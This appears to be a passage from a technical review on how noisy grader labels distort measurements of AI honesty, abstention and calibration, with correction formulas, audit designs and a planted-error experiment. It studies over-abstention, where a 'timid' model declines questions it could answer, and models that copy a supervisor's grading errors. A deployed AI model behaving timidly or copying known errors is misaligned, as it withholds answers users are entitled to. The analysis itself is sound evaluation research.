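Combining two approaches that don't use labels for hard questions has not worked reliably. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on both labels for easy questions and consistency, and also pooled the predictions of many probes. Both methods sometimes helped, but neither solved the problems the researchers had set.

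They also warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no labels to check the results. Li and Cai make the same point about weak supervision with their example of two worlds with identical predictions. A developer who relies on easy questions or on consistency therefore needs some checked answers to hard questions, if only to find out whether the method worked.

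Developers can afford a few hundred such answers in many fields, but experts have to choose the questions before they know which ones they can resolve. Some will stay unresolved, as in the review of Humanity's Last Exam. If a developer drops those questions from the sample, the developer will fit the cut-off only to hard questions that experts can resolve and won't have tested how the student behaves on the rest.

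## How can honesty be measured when the test labels are wrong too?

A faulty grader can still measure honesty usefully if experts recheck enough of its grades at each difficulty level. Otherwise, a test can rank a model that copied the grader's errors above one that corrected them.

### When the test repeats the supervisor's errors

Suppose a model answers 400 hard questions and gets 300 right. The grader rejects 49% of the right answers and accepts no wrong ones, so it passes only 153 answers, and the model's measured accuracy is 38% instead of 75%. With a penalty of λ = 1 for each wrong answer, the model's true score is 0.5 points per question, but its measured score is −0.24. The grader's errors therefore make the model appear to be bluffing when it should have said "I don't know" to every question.

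Suppose we train two students from this model. The first corrects all the supervisor's errors, so it answers the 300 questions it gets right and declines the other 100. The second has learned which right answers the grader rejects, so it gives only the 153 that the grader accepts. With correct grading, the first student scores 0.75 points per question and the second scores 0.38. If the same grader marks the test, the first scores 153 − 147 = 6 points, or 0.02 per question, and the second still scores 0.38.

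Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured a related bias, the tendency of large models to favor small models trained on their responses. They trained copies of a small model on 30,000 responses from different large models, then had those large models judge which copy replied better. They compared each judge's win rate for its own student with the average win rate that student got from both judges. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as judges, the win rate for a judge's own student was 24% above that average with one small model and 28% with another. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the excess was close to zero. The bias was strongest on subjective questions, so a grader with an answer key should show less of it than one without. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, the correlation between a grader's scores and the models' similarity to that grader averaged 0.84.

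### Recovering the true rate

If the grader's two error rates are known, a developer can solve the formula for η̄ to get the true rate:

η = (η̄ − ρ₋₁) / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₋₁).

In the example, the formula gives 0.3825/0.51 = 0.75. Epidemiologists have used it since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it as a way to estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as graders.

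A mistake in the error rates distorts the estimate more when the denominator is small. The table shows the estimate for the same model, whose true rate is 75%, when the developer gets the false rejection rate slightly wrong. In the last column, the grader also accepts 32% of wrong answers, which shrinks the denominator from 0.51 to 0.19.

| Assumed false rejection rate | No false acceptances | 32% false acceptances |
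|---|---|---|
| 44% | 68% | 59% |
| 49% (correct) | 75% | 75% |
| 54% | 83% | 102% |

Lee and colleagues also give the variance of the estimate. With n graded answers, and experts' verdicts on m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones, it is approximately

[η̄(1 − η̄)/n + η² · ρ₁(1 − ρ₁)/m₁ + (1 − η)² · ρ₋₁(1 − ρ₋₁)/m₀] / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₋₁)².

Suppose experts recheck 320 of the model's answers and find 240 right. Even with unlimited graded answers and no false acceptances, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of 9 points. The experts' verdicts alone give a margin of 5 points. With a grader this poor, the developer would do better to report the experts' figure.

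The correction is more useful when the grader is accurate and a few checks can be used to correct many verdicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 checked pairs of review comments to correct a model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The correction's denominator was 0.84, but the method assumes that the model's error rates are the same for all pairs.

The assumption that a grader's error rates are the same for every model can fail badly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was actually 5 points more accurate, but Mistral Large's uncorrected grades put it 13 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval from 19 to 49. The denominator in the correction was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only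 0.09 for Gemma's. A method that used separate expert labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at 15 points.

Abstention training creates the same problem because it changes which questions the student answers. If the student learns to decline hard questions, the ones it still answers are easier, and the grader makes fewer errors on them. A correction based on the grader's error rates before training would then be too large for scores measured after training.

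### An audit by difficulty

An audit should therefore estimate the error rates separately for easy and hard questions:

1. Sample several answers to each test question, and group the questions by the share that the grader marks right.
2. Have a second, unrelated grader mark the answers. Split each group by whether the two graders agree.
3. Draw answers at random from every group, one per question, since a bad key repeats the same error on every answer to its question.
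4. Have experts judge these answers without seeing either grader's verdict or which model wrote them.
5. For each group, report the share of right answers that the grader rejected and the share of wrong answers that it accepted.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, checked graders in a similar way, though without the split by difficulty. On 240 replies drawn at random, a language-model grader matched the blind labels 97% of the time and a string-matching grader 84%. On 60 replies where the two graders disagreed, the language-model grader matched 87% of the time and the string-matching grader 10%. Checking disagreements is an efficient way to find errors, but the random sample is needed to estimate how common they are. The developer also has to sample cases where the graders agree, because two models can make the same mistake. The close agreement between the two small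 graders that An and colleagues used therefore shows that they were consistent with each other, but not that they were right.

To estimate an error rate near 0.3 to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, the developer needs

1.96² · 0.3 · 0.7 / 0.05² ≈ 320

answers per group. For the false rejection rate, all 320 must be right answers, and for the false acceptance rate, all must be wrong ones. Three levels of difficulty, each split by agreement, would take at least 3,900 expert verdicts. If the model is right only 10% of the time on the hardest questions, finding 320 right answers there would take about 3,200 verdicts for that group alone.

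A rough figure is enough in that case, because when η is 0.1, a 30-point error in the false rejection rate changes η̄ by only 3 points. Lee and colleagues suggest checking about ten right and ten wrong answers first, then spending the remaining checks on whichever kind adds more to the variance.

Experts will leave some hard questions unresolved. The developer can find the range of possible accuracy by counting the answers to those questions first as all wrong and then as all right. If experts judge 200 of 320 answers right and 60 wrong and can't decide on the other 60, the model's accuracy is between 63% and 81%, not counting sampling error.

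Statistics can help find wrong labels. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the responses of 114 models to about 21,000 test questions and looked for questions on which stronger models were marked wrong more often than weaker ones. A language model judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels to be wrong. But Land and Bikel assumed that the labels of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, were right, because those labels are so hard to check. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), a study of errors in ImageNet, warns that judging labels by whether models agree with them can entrench the biases of current models.

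### Measures for abstention

No single number is enough to measure honesty. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) points out that accuracy over all questions favours guessing, while accuracy on attempted questions favours hedging. On its knowledge test, OpenAI's o3 scored higher than GPT-5 on the first measure but lower on the second. A developer should report the share of questions answered, the accuracy on those questions, and the rates of wrong answers and over-abstention. To measure over-abstention, the developer has to make the student answer the questions it declined and grade those answers.

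Suppose a test has 100 questions with a success probability of 0.97, 100 with 0.8 and 100 with 0.1. At λ = 3, a student should answer the first 200. The grader's errors are boundary-consistent, with symmetric flip rates of 2%, 25% and 10% for the three groups, in that order. The table compares a student that follows the best rule with a timid one that answers only the easiest 100.

| Measure | Best rule: true | Best rule: graded | Timid: true | Timid: graded |
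|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share answered | 67% | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 88.5% | 80% | 97% | 95% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 8% | 13% | 1% | 2% |
| Over-abstention, share of all questions | 0% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Points per question | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The test reverses the ranking and hides all of the timid student's over-abstention. The grader passes only 65% of answers in the middle group, below the 75% threshold, so declining those questions looks correct.

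Wrong labels also distort measured calibration in the same group, where a student that correctly reports a confidence of 0.8 would look 15 points overconfident. On the hardest questions, where the grader passes 18% of answers, a correct report of 0.1 would look 8 points underconfident. These errors partly cancel when averaged over the whole test, so calibration needs to be reported by group.

Many studies instead use AUC, also called AUROC, which scores how well a confidence measure ranks right answers above wrong ones. If grading errors are independent of confidence, then

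graded AUROC − ½ = (a + b − 1) · (true AUROC − ½),

where a is the share of accepted answers that are right and b the share of rejected answers that are wrong. In the opening example, a = 1 and b = 100/247 ≈ 0.4. A good confidence measure would fall from 0.9 to 0.66 and a poor one from 0.6 to 0.54, which makes the good one look much less useful than it is. This keeps the order of the measures, but errors that correlate with confidence can change it, as *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) explains. This could happen if both the grader and the confidence measure depend on the length of the answer.

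*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) compared seven confidence measures under human and automated grading and found both effects. The best measure's score usually dropped the most, and under bad graders it often ranked between fourth and sixth. The worst measures' scores dropped little or even improved. Each comparison used only about 100 answers from a small model. The paper also surveyed 61 papers that used automated graders to evaluate confidence measures, and found that only 14 had checked the grader against human grading.

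Deciding whether a reply counts as an abstention is also a form of labelling. For one model in Moon's study, a language-model grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a string-matching grader that looked for a refusal in the first sentence counted 1%. Moon also tested whether models answered more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold. They did by 6 points on average according to the language-model grader, but the difference was −3 points with the string-matching grader.

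A high abstention rate isn't evidence of good judgement. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions with a stated threshold of t = 0.75. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than a percentage point. A test should therefore vary the penalty and check that the student's abstention rate changes.

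### What happened when researchers corrected the labels

Correcting test labels has sometimes changed the ranking of models a great deal. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin et al., 2026) corrected 100 examples from BIRD, the database-query test, and re-ran 16 systems. Some moved by as many as nine places. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The rank correlation between the old and new results was 0.32. A hundred examples are few for separating similar systems, but the same examples before correction had reproduced the ranking on the full test fairly well, with a correlation of 0.85.

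Other corrections hardly changed rankings. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) corrected or removed about 16% of the examples in a fact-checking test. Most models' scores rose by roughly 10 points or more, but no listed model moved more than one place. *BenchMarker* (2026) removed badly written multiple-choice questions and found shifts of up to two places. When Haas and colleagues rebuilt SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 55.1% to 55.6%.

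*BigO(Bench)* (2025), a programming benchmark, explains that a wrong answer key lowers all models' scores together, so its effect largely cancels when two models are compared. In a simulation with 15% wrong labels, shared errors changed the difference between two models by about 0.6 points, compared with 1.5 points if each model had its own errors. But the errors cancel only if both models are equally likely to match them. They don't cancel when a student that copies its supervisor is compared with one that corrects it, because the first is more likely to match the wrong labels.

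Humanity's Last Exam provides the clearest evidence on confidence. After Zhai and colleagues revised some of the test's questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 points to 28 on those questions and from 45 to 36 on the whole test. Much of the model's apparent overconfidence on the revised questions therefore came from errors in the test. The reviewers saw several models' attempts while correcting the questions, which may have biased the corrections somewhat in the models' favour.

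### A correct average doesn't identify the errors

The correction recovers the number of right answers but not which ones they are. In the opening example, the grader rejected 247 answers, of which 147 were right. The labels don't distinguish those 147 from the other 100, so each rejected answer has about a 60% chance of being right.

Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise* that even a method that correctly estimates the total number of errors will misjudge individual cases, at a rate equal to the chance that a label is wrong given what is known about it. They call this a "lottery of mistakes". An accurate average is therefore of little help to someone who relies on one answer.

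A proposed score called *ambiguity* is meant to find the riskiest cases. To compute it, a developer uses the noisy labels and an assumed error rate to generate many plausible versions of the true labels, then trains a model on each version. A case's ambiguity is the share of models whose prediction differs from their own version's label for that case. The developer could send the most ambiguous honesty labels to experts first. But the method needs the right error rates, and each retraining of a language model would take a lot of compute.

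### An experiment to separate correcting from copying

Real labels are a poor basis for measuring copying, because nobody knows exactly where their errors are. A better experiment would start with correct labels and plant known errors:

1. Choose questions that a program can grade perfectly, such as generated arithmetic, and estimate the student's success probability on each from many samples.
2. Make several sets of training labels with the same share of errors, say 15%. Spread the errors evenly in one set, concentrate them near the abstention threshold in another, and put them on the hardest questions in a third.
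3. Make two versions of each set. In one, choose the mislabelled questions at random within each level of difficulty. In the other, tie the errors to a recognisable feature, such as answers that are fractions. Plant false acceptances and false rejections separately.
4. Train a copy of the student on each set, and another on clean labels.
5. Test all the students on new questions with clean labels, and count how often each one does what the planted errors would have taught it.

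Suppose the planted errors mark correct fraction answers as wrong, and the student trained on them then declines 45% of new fraction questions that it should answer. If a student trained on clean labels declines 15% of the same questions, the planted errors account for the other 30 percentage points. With 320 such questions, the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points.

But the student may have become more cautious about everything, so the developer also compares the two students on equally difficult questions whose answers are not fractions. If the student declines 40% of those too, and the clean one declines 15%, then 25 of the 30 points are general caution and only 5 are specific to fractions. If both decline 15%, the first student has copied the supervisor's particular mistake. Random errors share no feature that a student could learn, so the developer can look for copies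 of them only on the training questions, where a repeated error would suggest memorisation.

Land and Bikel made a similar count using errors they found rather than planted. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they detected, compared with 38% for other reward models. They could not tell whether the model had been trained on the test data or had adapted too closely to the benchmark. Planting errors would remove that ambiguity.

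*AutoRefine* (2026) shows why items wrongly labelled good and items wrongly labelled bad should be counted separately. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels on a set of program changes and had Claude Opus 4.8 look for doubtful ones. It set aside 13 of the 24 good changes mislabelled as bad, but kept 19 of the 22 bad changes mislabelled as good. The prompt asked it to favour keeping good changes, which explains some of the difference.

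Li and Cai give a theoretical reason to count errors in the student's behaviour rather than in the labels. In their linear setting, deciding how much to trust each supervisor based on the supervisors' own errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best choice, because the student may remove one supervisor's errors and keep another's.

The experiment should also use at least two penalties, such as λ = 1 and λ = 3. Symmetric label errors don't change the best rule when the threshold is 0.5, as it is at λ = 1, so a student could pass the test there and still decline far too often at λ = 3.
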